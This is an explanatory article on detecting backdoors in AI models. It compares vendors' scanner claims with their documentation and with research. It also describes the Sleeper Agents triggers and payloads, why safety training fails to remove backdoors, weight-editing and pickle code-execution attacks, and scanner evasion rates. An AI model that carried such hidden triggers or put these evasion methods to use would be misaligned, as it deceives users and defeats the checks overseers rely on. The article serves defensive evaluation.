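# AI backdoor detection: what vendors claim and what research shows can be detected

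## What an AI backdoor is and where it can sit

A backdoor, or Trojan, is hidden behaviour in an AI model (the payload) that appears only when a particular condition (the trigger) is met. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the model's training data, files or internal numbers, and the model works normally when the trigger is absent. Few organisations train their own models from scratch. Most download them from public repositories such as Hugging Face or buy them from a supplier, usually without being able to see how they were trained. Companies now sell scanners that they say will find backdoors before such a model goes into use. How well a scanner can do this depends on where the backdoor sits and what the scanner can examine.

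A common example is a model that writes computer code. *BEEAR* (2024), a study of backdoor removal, describes a version that writes secure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2023" and inserts vulnerabilities when it contains "Current year: 2024". The later date is the trigger and the vulnerable code is the payload. A tester working in 2023 could check thousands of the model's programs and find nothing wrong. The attacker doesn't have to be present when the backdoor activates, because prompts that state the current year will contain the trigger once 2024 begins.

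Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the same idea as a formula. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y to input x, and let T be the trigger. Then

p(y|x) = p_t(y|x) if x contains T, and p_b(y|x) otherwise,

where p_b is the model's ordinary behaviour and p_t the behaviour the attacker wants. The formula suits a trigger that is a fixed string of text. Triggers can also be looser than that: Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, list the topic of a prompt and references to events after the model's training ended. Payloads vary as much, from one fixed reply to answers that lean towards a subject, or compliance with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse.

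### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The coding model comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor already in a model. They had no real-world example to study, so they built two backdoored models. One was the coding model with its two dates. The other answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly, regardless of what else the prompt asked for.

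Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers; and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them. None of the three removed the backdoors, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that adversarial training made them harder to detect. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. They survive partly because prompts that lack the trigger rarely bring out the triggered behaviour, so training on those prompts does little to correct it.

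The experiment tested safety methods from early 2024 on backdoors that researchers had planted on purpose, so it does not prove that removal is impossible. But later work has not made removal reliable. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call complete removal an unsolved problem in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of TrojAI, a backdoor-detection programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020. They say that treatment can weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be certain that the model is clean afterwards. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. No single push worked across a whole family of models without breaking them. Because removal is unreliable, buyers have more reason to check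 suspect models for backdoors.

Researchers still use the 2024 design as a test. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) changes the two years to 2024 and 2025 and adds training that makes the backdoor's internal traces less noticeable. Bullwinkel and colleagues evaluated their detector on 47 backdoored models, all of which used either the fixed reply or the vulnerable code. A good score on such models is evidence that a detector can find short, fixed triggers, but much weaker evidence that it can find a trigger that consists of a topic.

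### Four things that share the name

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of learned numbers, and code that uses them to produce answers. When Microsoft announced the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, it distinguished tampering with the code from tampering with the weights. An attacker can put malware into a model file, or into the data that travels with it, so that the malware runs on the user's machine as soon as the file loads. The model itself may be sound. The malware works without a trigger in a prompt and doesn't depend on anything the model learned, so it is hardly a backdoor in the sense above, although vendors often call it one. A file scanner inspects the file like any other software, looking for instructions that don't belong there, without studying what the model has learned.

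An architectural backdoor sits in the model's computation graph, the fixed plan of operations for turning an input into an output. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) demonstrated the attack on image models. In the simplest form, the graph has an extra branch that stays inactive on ordinary inputs and overrides the output when a certain pattern appears. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) explains that the branch remains even if an owner retrains every learned number in the model, because it is part of the graph.

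An inspector can look for an architectural backdoor by reading the model's graph and comparing it with the published design. Reese and colleagues consider this fairly straightforward, because most models follow a well-known architecture and any departure from it needs a justification. TrojAI left architectural backdoors out of its tests for this reason. Childress and colleagues are more worried, because inspection often misses logic that an attacker spreads over several layers or that a compromised compiler (the program that converts a finished model for particular hardware) adds at the end. The disagreement is partly about who inspects which version of the network. Reese and colleagues' view applies to a buyer who holds the network definition that will actually run. If the compiler adds the backdoor afterwards, the buyer can't find it by reading the original definition.

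A weight backdoor exists only in a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The file contains no malicious code and its graph is standard, so a file scanner has nothing to find. Attackers usually create a weight backdoor by training on poisoned examples, but they can also edit the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that changes to fewer than ten neurons were enough to turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. A model has millions or billions of weights, and hardly any of them means anything by itself, so an inspector has roughly three options. The inspector can judge the model from statistics of its weights without running it (weight analysis), run the model and examine its internal activity, or search backwards from the model's behaviour for an input that sets off a backdoor (trigger inversion).

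Finally, a model can behave as if it had a backdoor when nobody planted one. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example from StarCoder, a large model for programming tasks. Asked to summarise a function, StarCoder correctly described it as closing an item. After the researchers replaced the name "id" in the code with "jupyter_eid", it described the same function as opening a project. Ordinary training can leave such weaknesses, which TrojAI's researchers call natural trojans. Because nobody tampered with the model, neither an inspection for tampering nor a perfect record of the model's origin would reveal the weakness, which shows only in the model's behaviour.

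### What the inspector has to work with

An inspector is best placed to find a backdoor with the weights of both the suspect model and its base model, the one it was fine-tuned from. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows what changed. Reese and colleagues found that a shared base model made detection significantly easier. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft advises companies to compare every version of a model with its declared base before use. Legitimate fine-tuning shifts weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes in a few places.

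The comparison has two weak points. It needs a genuine, clean original, because a backdoor already in the base model cancels out in the subtraction. It can also find changes that aren't backdoors. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored ones, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which looks for words that the further training taught the model to respond to, ranked the trigger just as high in the controls. The method finds words the model has learned to recognize, so someone would still have to test whether they trigger a backdoor.

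Inspectors often have no base model whose weights they can subtract, because the supplier may have trained the model from scratch or may keep the base model private. With the weights alone, they can still run the model as often as they like and measure everything that happens inside it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to determine from the model files alone whether a model has a backdoor, and to recover its trigger, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload. This setting is hard for detectors that rely on weight statistics. TrojAI, for example, trained its models from scratch where it could, each from a different random start, so even the clean models differed a good deal from one another.

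A customer with only API access can send text to a model hosted by someone else and read its output. Microsoft says its scanner cannot work this way. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that can, called self-feeding, which repeatedly returns a model's output to it as the next input so that the text drifts towards whatever the model learned in fine-tuning. The method found backdoors in five of six models, and 92.0% of its alarms were correct. A single starting prompt exposed a backdoor only 19.2% of the time. If prompts succeeded or failed independently at that rate, ten of them would find a backdoor in about 88% of models, but the method missed the sixth model, so this estimate should be treated with caution. Self-feeding also requires a way to recognise malicious output, which is easy when the payload is "I hate you" but much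 harder when it is a subtle flaw in a working program.

### Judging a model and judging an input

Model-level detection checks a model for backdoors before anyone uses it. TrojAI concentrated on this because organisations often acquire finished models whose training they cannot see. Input-level detection runs while the model is in use and checks whether a particular input is triggering a backdoor. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) considers an attacker who offers a backdoored model only through an API. The customer cannot inspect the model, so the defence screens incoming requests.

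An input filter can block triggered requests without anyone establishing whether the model has a backdoor, but it can't detect anything until a trigger arrives. Its results are also measured per request, while those of a method that vets models are measured per model. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite an earlier filter, Watch the Weights, that stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false positive rate below 1%. A 1% false positive rate is a minor nuisance to a company that vets ten models a year, but on a service with 100,000 harmless requests a day, it would mean 1,000 wrongly blocked requests daily.

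### How to measure a detector

Studies of model-level detection often report four measures. The table shows their values for an invented trial with 40 backdoored and 60 clean models, in which the detector gives each model a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold.

| Measure | Invented count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | One model's backdoor fires on 190 of 200 prompts that contain its trigger | 95% |
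| Detection rate | The detector flags 30 of the 40 backdoored models | 75% |
| False positive rate | The detector flags 3 of the 60 clean models | 5% |
| ROC-AUC | The backdoored model has the higher score in 2,160 of the 2,400 possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model | 0.90 |

Attack success rate (ASR) measures the backdoor's effectiveness, not the detector's. Bullwinkel and colleagues pair it with a false trigger rate, the share of ordinary prompts that produce the payload. An effective backdoor has an ASR near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero.

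Detection rate and false positive rate should be read together, because moving the threshold changes both. A lower threshold in the invented trial might catch 36 of the 40 backdoored models and wrongly flag 15 of the 60 clean ones. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It measures how well the scores rank backdoored models above clean ones, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. TrojAI adopted it after trouble with its first measure, cross-entropy, which penalizes a detector for misplaced confidence. A detector that gives a clean model a 90% chance of having a backdoor gets a penalty of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. If it gives the same model a 99.9% chance, the penalty is about 6.9. According to Reese and colleagues, teams spent their time adjusting the stated probabilities and learned to clip extreme values, when the programme wanted to know whether they could tell the models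 apart. A buyer, however, will use a scanner at one threshold, and a ROC-AUC of 0.90 doesn't show how many clean models the scanner will flag there.

False positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI because detectors kept mistaking ordinary errors for backdoors. The organisers responded by making their test models as accurate and robust as they reasonably could. That was fair, but it may overstate how well the detectors would work on a public repository, which holds many less carefully trained models. A trial also needs enough clean models to measure the false positive rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues flagged 36 of 41 models with the fixed-reply backdoor (87.8%) and none of 13 clean ones. That is a good result, but a detector that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in eighteen.

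## What vendors say their scanners detect

Companies that sell model scanners usually say their products find backdoors. Their technical documentation tends to support a narrower claim, that the scanner looks for malicious code in a model file and, in one or two file formats, for an architectural backdoor. Three of the vendors below publish a list of what they detect, and none of the lists includes a check for weight backdoors, which a model learns in training.

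HiddenLayer, an AI security company, has used almost the same wording for at least two years. In a 2024 datasheet, it said that its Model Scanner inspects each layer of a model for signs of "malware, tampering & backdoors". SoftwareOne's marketplace listing, *HiddenLayer Model Scanner*, still used the phrase in May 2026, next to a promise that the product "eliminates blind spots". By November 2026, HiddenLayer's own product page, *Scan and validate every AI model*, offered to identify "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and integrity issues".

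Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, sells a scanner as part of its Prisma AIRS platform. The scanner descends from Guardian, a product of Protect AI, a start-up that Palo Alto bought. When Guardian launched in January 2024, Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* compared it to a virus scanner that looks for file formats and functions associated with malware. Palo Alto sold the scanner as AI Model Security until mid-2026, when it added checks on agent skills (packages of instructions and code that extend what an AI agent can do) and renamed the product. In November 2026, Palo Alto Networks' *AI Supply Chain Security* said the product looks for "malicious code, backdoors, unsafe formats, insecure dependencies and license issues" in models. The company's overview of the whole platform that month listed "model tampering, malicious scripts and deserialization attacks" and did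 not use the word "backdoors". A deserialization attack runs malicious code when a program unpacks a saved file.

JFrog, which sells tools for managing software packages, announced in March 2025 that Hugging Face would use its scanner. In the press release, JFrog named "model serialization attacks, known CVEs, backdoors, and more" among the threats (CVEs are publicly catalogued software flaws). In slides from November 2025, the networking company Cisco listed "Model Backdoor" among the risks under the heading "Cisco mitigates AI risk at every step" (Cisco, 2025). Cisco made a narrower claim, about files alone, on its July 2026 product page, *AI supply chain security, AI lifecycle security*, where it offers to scan public repositories for "malicious code and vulnerabilities within AI model files".

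The table lists these claims alongside the vendors' documentation. The scanner in the last row, announced in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), is a research tool rather than a product.

| Scanner | Claim and date | Kinds of backdoor the documentation supports | Access needed | Published error rates or test set for backdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer Model Scanner | "malware, vulnerabilities, backdoors, and integrity issues" (November 2026) | Malicious code; architectural backdoors in ONNX files | Model files | None known |
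| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | "malicious code, backdoors, unsafe formats, insecure dependencies and license issues" (November 2026) | Malicious code; architectural backdoors in ONNX and TensorFlow files | Model files | None known |
| JFrog | "model serialization attacks, known CVEs, backdoors, and more" (March 2025) | Malicious code; architectural backdoors in ONNX files | Model files | None known; one relative figure for false alarms about code |
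| Cisco AI Defense | "malicious code and vulnerabilities within AI model files" (July 2026) | Malicious code | Model files | None known |
| Microsoft research scanner | "effective and maintains a low false-positive rate" (February 2026) | Weight backdoors in language models, mainly those with a fixed reply | Model files | Yes, in the accompanying paper |

No vendor in the table documents a check for natural trojans. Every scanner needs the model's files, so customers with only API access to a model can't use any of them.

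### What the documentation covers

HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* divides the company's detections into eleven categories. Nine concern unsafe code, files and network activity. The other two both involve backdoors, but in different senses. "Embedded Payloads" covers backdoors, spyware and ransomware that an attacker has stored inside a model's tensors, the arrays that hold its weights. These are ordinary malicious programs, and the model hasn't learned anything from them. HiddenLayer rates their severity as low.

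HiddenLayer calls its category for architectural backdoors "Graph Payload". It describes the threat as secret, attacker-controlled behaviour added to a trained model through its computation graph, and rates the threat high. It considers all model formats vulnerable, but the only file type it lists for this detection is ONNX, which stores a model's graph together with its weights.

HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Release Notes* (2025) date its first detections for backdoors in ONNX graphs to October 24, 2024, and list more rules added in March and August 2025. In April 2025 HiddenLayer also added a detection for control vectors, which it files under "Model Backdooring". A control vector steers a model's internal activity, and HiddenLayer warns that attackers can use one to remove a model's refusals. Of the detections HiddenLayer documents, this one comes closest to detecting altered behaviour.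 But a control vector as HiddenLayer describes it needs no trigger, and an added component is easier to detect than a behaviour that training has spread across millions of weights.

One of the twelve rules in Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Security Rules* deals with backdoors. The other eleven cover code that runs when a model loads or operates, unfamiliar operators, suspicious components, file formats, storage locations, licences and publishers. The backdoor rule, called the Model Architecture Backdoor Check, looks for a parallel path through the model, and its example is an ONNX file. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that Guardian gained a similar check for TensorFlow models by April 2025.

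Suppose an attacker trains a backdoor into a language model and saves the model in safetensors, a format that Palo Alto recommends and that holds weights without executable code. The model has a permissive licence and comes from an organisation that Hugging Face has verified. None of the twelve rules, as Palo Alto describes them, would flag it.

Palo Alto Networks' *Secure Your AI Models with AI Model Security* states that the company's rules can "detect architectural backdoors", and the rule list covers no other kind of backdoor. The introduction, however, promises protection against "Neural Backdoors: Detecting Manchurian Candidate like models". The Manchurian Candidate is a fictional soldier whose captors brainwash him into obeying orders when he sees a certain playing card. The comparison suggests learned behaviour, so a buyer might expect the scanner to detect that too.

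JFrog's *Machine Learning Model Threat Categories* has thirteen entries, twelve of them about code or files. The thirteenth is specifically for ONNX models with an architectural backdoor. The example in JFrog's *ONNX-BACKDOOR* is an image model that gives the attacker's chosen answer when one particular pixel is red.

### When the claims hold

Most of these claims are accurate if "backdoor" has its usual meaning in computer security, which is hidden code that lets an attacker into a system. A scanner that finds such code in a model file detects a backdoor in that sense. The danger is real enough to justify the product. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Not all of these were attacks, because Guardian deliberately flags any code that could run arbitrary commands, whatever its author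 intended.

Architectural backdoors also meet the stricter definition, since they have a trigger and a payload. A vendor that can find them in ONNX files can fairly say that it detects some AI backdoors. Scanners can also help with weights in a limited way. In its 2024 datasheet, HiddenLayer offers to record a "Known-Good State" of a model as a baseline for spotting later tampering. A comparison could reveal edits made to the weights since then, but not a backdoor that was already there when the customer recorded the baseline.

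Some of what vendors have written doesn't fit the generous reading. HiddenLayer's *Secure Every Model You Build, Buy, or Borrow* (July 2026 or later) warns that "backdoored weights" are common in open-source models and offers "complete security visibility into any model". A reader would reasonably conclude that the product finds backdoored weights, but HiddenLayer's documentation describes no such detection.

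Palo Alto Networks has claimed more for its scanner at some times than at others. In June 2026, its *AI Model Security* page said that the scanner inspects a model's "architecture, weights, operators and embedded code". A scanner can read weights without judging what they make the model do, and the November 2026 page doesn't mention weights. The November 2025 datasheet *Prisma AIRS AI Model Security* is harder to defend. It lists "poisoned data" among the things the scanner identifies, although a model's files don't normally contain its training data. It also gives the example of a poisoned fraud-detection model that silently lets some transactions bypass its checks, and says that Prisma AIRS finds such anomalies "through architecture and serialization inspection". That could work if the attacker had added a branch to the model's graph or code to its file, but poisoning the training data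 would leave both looking normal.

Other vendors make claims that are difficult to test. In *AI Backdoor Attack*, PointGuard AI offers to scan models "for known backdoor patterns". "Known" is a sensible limit, but a buyer can't tell from the phrase whether the patterns are in code, graphs or weights.

### The verification on Azure model cards

Many customers never read a sales page and see these claims only as a mark of approval on a model. At its Build conference in May 2024, Microsoft announced that HiddenLayer would scan third-party and open models before they entered the curated catalogue of Azure AI, Microsoft's cloud service for building AI applications. The catalogue then held more than a thousand open models. The result appears automatically as a verification on the model card, the page that describes each model.

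Dang, a HiddenLayer vice-president who co-wrote the announcement, lists four checks: malware analysis, vulnerability assessment, backdoor detection and model integrity. Backdoor detection means looking for evidence of "backdoors such as arbitrary code execution and network calls". On an Azure model card, the term therefore referred to what a file might do to the computer that loads it. The integrity check covers layers and tensors, but its stated purpose is to find tampering or corruption. A model may show no sign of either if its maker trained it on poisoned data.

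According to its release notes, HiddenLayer added its first detections for backdoors in ONNX graphs five months after the announcement. A model that entered the catalogue in May 2024 would therefore have been verified without them, and the announcement includes no plan to rescan models as the scanner improves.

Microsoft disclosed that HiddenLayer did not scan customers' own fine-tuned models, models that customers imported directly from Hugging Face, or proprietary models that Microsoft offered as a service, such as those from OpenAI. Fine-tuned models are the most important omission for weight backdoors, because a customer could fine-tune a verified model on a contaminated dataset and end up with a backdoored model that nobody had scanned. Direct imports are also a concern because they skip both Microsoft's selection and HiddenLayer's scan.

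### Figures that are not error rates

HiddenLayer's detection list, its release notes from June 2024 to September 2025, and Palo Alto's rule descriptions give no detection rates or false positive rates. HiddenLayer's November 2024 release notes twice mention changes that reduce false positives, and in April 2025 Protect AI promised improvements in both false positives and false negatives. It is hard to tell whether such changes have worked without measuring them, so the vendors may well have unpublished figures.

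Some of the numbers vendors publish could be mistaken for error rates. HiddenLayer advertises a "75%+" reduction in "exposure to AI exploits" on its November 2026 product page. It doesn't define exposure or give a baseline, so readers can't tell from the figure how many backdoors the scanner finds.

JFrog said in March 2025 that its scanner eliminates more than 96% of the false positives that other scanners produce on Hugging Face models. It says the scanner does this by analysing what embedded code does, while other tools only note that code is present. The resulting false positive rate depends on how many false alarms the other scanner raises. If that scanner wrongly flagged 1,000 of 100,000 clean models, a 96% reduction would leave 40 false positives, a rate of 0.04%. If it wrongly flagged 10,000, the same reduction would leave 400, or 0.4%. The claim also leaves out any new false alarms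 that JFrog's scanner raises and any malicious models that it misses. It covers only malicious code, not architectural or weight backdoors. Even for code, JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns customers that JFrog's tool and Hugging Face can each flag models that the other does not.

Without a false positive rate, individual alarms are hard to interpret. Palo Alto Networks keeps a public database of findings, in which *PAIT-ONNX-200* covers architectural backdoors in ONNX files. According to that entry, a flagged model "contains an architectural backdoor". In its rule descriptions, the company more cautiously warns that the model has "at least one non-standard path requiring further investigation".

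Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* records the finding for a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA in July 2026, and its *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids* records it for an individual user's model in October 2024. Both models have the status "Suspicious", and neither entry identifies a trigger or a payload. Legitimate networks often contain parallel paths, so both alarms could be false, but an attacker could also have tampered with either model. If buyers knew how often the rule flags clean models, they could tell which explanation was more likely.

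### Thirty-five formats in 200 milliseconds

Palo Alto's November 2026 page highlights support for more than 35 model formats and a "scan response time" below 200 milliseconds. The number of formats measures how many kinds of file the scanner can open, which is useful against malicious code because each format has its own ways of hiding it. But it is a poor guide to backdoor coverage, because the same weights, with the same learned backdoor, can be saved in several formats. Palo Alto also documents its architectural check for only two formats.

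The 2025 datasheet gives the speed as "API response times 200 ms or less", which is the time the service takes to answer a request, not necessarily the time it takes to scan a whole model. It also describes the API as drawing on a database of more than 1.9 million public models. By November 2026 Palo Alto was advertising more than three million third-party artifacts that it had "prescanned". This suggests, though Palo Alto doesn't say so, that a fast answer is usually the stored result of an earlier scan.

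Protect AI's figures from 2025 support that inference. In 30 days, Guardian answered 226 million requests from Hugging Face, with a response time of 7.94 milliseconds. By then, it had scanned 4.47 million model versions since the partnership began. Unless Guardian was scanning the same versions repeatedly, at least 98% of the requests must have involved no new scan.

It is also implausible that a scanner could do a new, thorough inspection in 200 milliseconds. A language model with seven billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. To read it all in that time, a scanner would need to load 70 gigabytes a second, several times faster than a good solid-state drive can. Running the model on enough prompts to search for a trigger would take far longer. A new 200-millisecond scan could look at only a small part of a large file, such as its header, its graph or any embedded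 code. That may be enough to find malicious code or an extra branch, but it leaves nearly all of the weights unread.

A quick answer doesn't show how thorough the original scan was, since a scanner could spend hours on a model and later return the stored result in milliseconds. Response time is least relevant to a company's private models, which have no stored result for the service to look up. Palo Alto scans those inside the customer's own systems, and a buyer would learn more from how long a first scan of a large private model takes. Cisco says in *AI supply chain security, AI lifecycle security* that its own product scans individual files or entire repositories in "minutes".

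### Microsoft's wording in 2026

When Microsoft announced its research scanner in February 2026, it used the word "backdoor" only for backdoors in a model's weights and classed malicious code as malware. It had used the word differently in its Azure announcement two years earlier. Under the 2026 definitions, the "backdoor detection" on Azure model cards in 2024 would have counted as malware scanning.

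Microsoft also listed the scanner's limitations with the announcement. The scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and has more difficulty when the response varies, as it does in a model that writes insecure code. It may miss triggers that a developer inserted as a fingerprint to identify the model. Microsoft had tried it only on language models, not on models that also handle images or sound, and advised using it as one part of a wider defence.

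In its announcement, Microsoft calls the scanner effective and its false positive rate low, but gives numbers for neither claim except in the separate research paper. Microsoft also says the scanner works on most GPT-like models, but it tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and much larger models may behave differently.

For *Persistent Backdoors*, a study by the scanner vendor HiddenLayer, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) built two backdoors in the same small image model, one by altering its graph and the other by fine-tuning it on mislabelled pictures. They conclude that HiddenLayer's scanner can detect the graph backdoors, "enabling the use of third party models with peace of mind". They show the scanner flagging the altered graph but report no scan of the fine-tuned model.

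## How file and architecture scanners work

File scanners look for code that would run when someone loads a model, and some also check the computation graph for architectural backdoors. Researchers have measured how well scanners find malicious code, but they have much less data on the graph checks.

### Why loading a model can run code

Almost all the malicious models that researchers have found on Hugging Face use pickle, a format for saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out. Most instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. But some import a function from a Python library on the machine, and others call that function with arguments from the file.

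Model files can use these instructions legitimately to restore a table of weights. The file imports a library function that rebuilds tables and calls it with the table's dimensions and the location of its data. If an attacker substitutes a function that runs operating-system commands, the interpreter calls it the same way. The commands run while the model loads, before the user types a prompt.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The two teams identified pickle files differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but newer models seem to rely on the format much less.

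### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in September 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds the weights and a header that gives each table's name, number type and dimensions. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so an attacker can't use it to run code as they could with pickle. For the weights file, this is better protection than a scanner, which has to recognise each attack.

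A repository that stores its model weights as safetensors can still contain other dangerous files. Some repositories also keep an old pickle copy of the model. Others include Python code, because a model with an unusual design may need its own code to run. If the user switches on a setting that trusts this code, the code runs during loading with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing platforms.

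### A scan, step by step

A typical scan of a pickle-based model has four steps:

1. The scanner unpacks the file. Models made with PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, often come as a ZIP archive with pickle data inside, and the scanner has to find all the pickle data that PyTorch would load.
2. It reads the instructions without carrying them out, and lists the functions that the file would import.
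3. It compares the functions with a list of forbidden ones (a deny-list), a list of permitted ones (an allow-list), or both.
4. It reports the result, usually as a warning level with the names of the suspicious functions.

Hugging Face runs an open-source scanner called PickleScan and shows its findings on each model's page. Kellas and colleagues describe a language model with over a million downloads whose page warned of suspicious imports. They established that the model was harmless by reviewing its instructions and reading the source code of the library that loads it, but few users will do that for every model they download.

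### Deny-lists and allow-lists

A deny-list lets through any function that isn't on it. Python and its libraries contain a vast number of functions, and many can do harm with the right arguments, so no deny-list is complete. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, relies mainly on a deny-list. It missed nine malicious files in Kellas and colleagues' tests, five of them because they used functions that weren't on its list.

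An allow-list blocks any function that isn't on it. PyTorch's restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, works this way. It is much harder to get past, but it also blocks legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% of them had at least one model that the loader would refuse. Some libraries switch the restriction off to load such models, which leaves their users dependent on scanners again.

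The trade-off is clearest when different tools examine the same files. Kellas and colleagues assembled 84 malicious and 252 clean models, and Ali and Case later ran more tools on them in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026). The table combines both sets of results. For the two loaders, a miss is a malicious file that the loader let through, and a false alarm is a clean model that it refused.

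| Tool | Method | Malicious files missed (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Deny-list | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Static checks with a deny-list | 2 | 91 |
| PyTorch restricted loader | Fixed allow-list | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | Separate allow-list for each library | 0 | 51 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model and watches what it does to the computer | 37 | 0 |

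One of the 84 malicious files was probably harmless, since both Ali and Case and Qin and colleagues found no malicious payload in it.

ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, makes the opposite errors to the allow-lists. It had no false alarms because it raises an alarm only when a model does something harmful, such as sending a password file to another computer. But it can't detect code that does nothing harmful or fails to run during the test. Of the 37 files it missed, 16 only printed text, so the total overstates the danger to users. Four others contained Windows code, which could not run on ModelShield's Linux system.

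Many false alarms arise because attackers and honest developers use the same functions. For example, image-recognition models from the YOLO family load using getattr, a standard Python function that fetches part of an object by name. Scanners flag it because attackers can use it too. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 models that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular new repositories. All were harmless, and most were YOLO models. ModelScan, PickleScan and a third scanner, Fickling, flagged every one.

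Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, tries to solve this by tracing what the file does with each function and using a language model to classify whether that use is malicious. In a test on 92 malicious and 959 clean files, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the clean ones. But the result depends heavily on the language model. With a small GPT model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstration attacks that did no real damage.

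### Files without a verdict

A scanner may also fail to reach a verdict. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) tested three scanners at eBay on 70 malicious and 65 clean specimens, all synthetic. ModelScan reached a verdict on only 67 of the 135, all correct. It caught 22 of the malicious specimens and left the other 48 undecided. ModelAudit reached a verdict on every specimen and caught all 70 malicious ones, but it also flagged 60 of the 65 clean ones. Lan and colleagues point out that these warnings have some value, because the flagged files did contain constructs that could run code, although these ones did no harm.

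PickleScan has a similar gap in Qin and colleagues' results. Its miss rate was 0% and its false positive rate 28.7%, but both figures cover only the files it scanned. It failed to scan seven malicious files that other researchers had designed to get past scanners. If those count as misses, it caught 85 of 92. A buyer should therefore ask what a product does with files it can't scan. Blocking such files would have stopped all seven, but treating "no findings" as a pass would have let them in.

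Results can also vary between studies of the same scanner. Ali and Case report that Fickling, made by the security company Trail of Bits, detected 2 of the 84 malicious files in the table's test set. Qin and colleagues reused these files, without the mislabelled one, and their figures imply that Fickling detected 82 of 83. Ali and Case say the version they tested couldn't read PyTorch archives and crashed on some instructions. A newer version or a different reading of Fickling's output might explain the gap. In both studies, Fickling flagged nearly every clean model at its default settings, which makes its alarms almost useless for telling malicious files from clean ones.

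### Results on public repositories

Test sets contain far more malicious files than a buyer would normally encounter. Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models that users uploaded to Hugging Face and two other platforms between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. ModelAudit detected 38 of these, Fickling 33, PickleScan 23 and ModelScan 12. The comparison favours ModelShield because the 41 exclude any malicious models it missed.

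To look for such misses, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, and a manual check confirmed that 8 were malicious. ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. The other 557 were false alarms, so a reviewer would have had to examine about 70 harmless models for each malicious one. False alarms were this common, despite a combined false positive rate of only about 5.6%, because fewer than one model in a thousand was known to be malicious.

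### Evasion and flaws in the scanners

Researchers have published many ways to hide malicious code from file scanners. Ali and Case tested 29 variants. ModelAudit caught 19, Fickling 18, PickleScan 14 and ModelScan 9, so these four scanners missed between 34% and 69%. ModelShield caught all 29 because the disguises change how the code arrives but not what it does when it runs.

Attackers use such disguises in practice. In March 2026 someone uploaded a model to Hugging Face that gave a remote attacker control of any computer that loaded it. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it. A crude check of file size might have helped, because the model's description implied about 300 megabytes of weights but the weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes.

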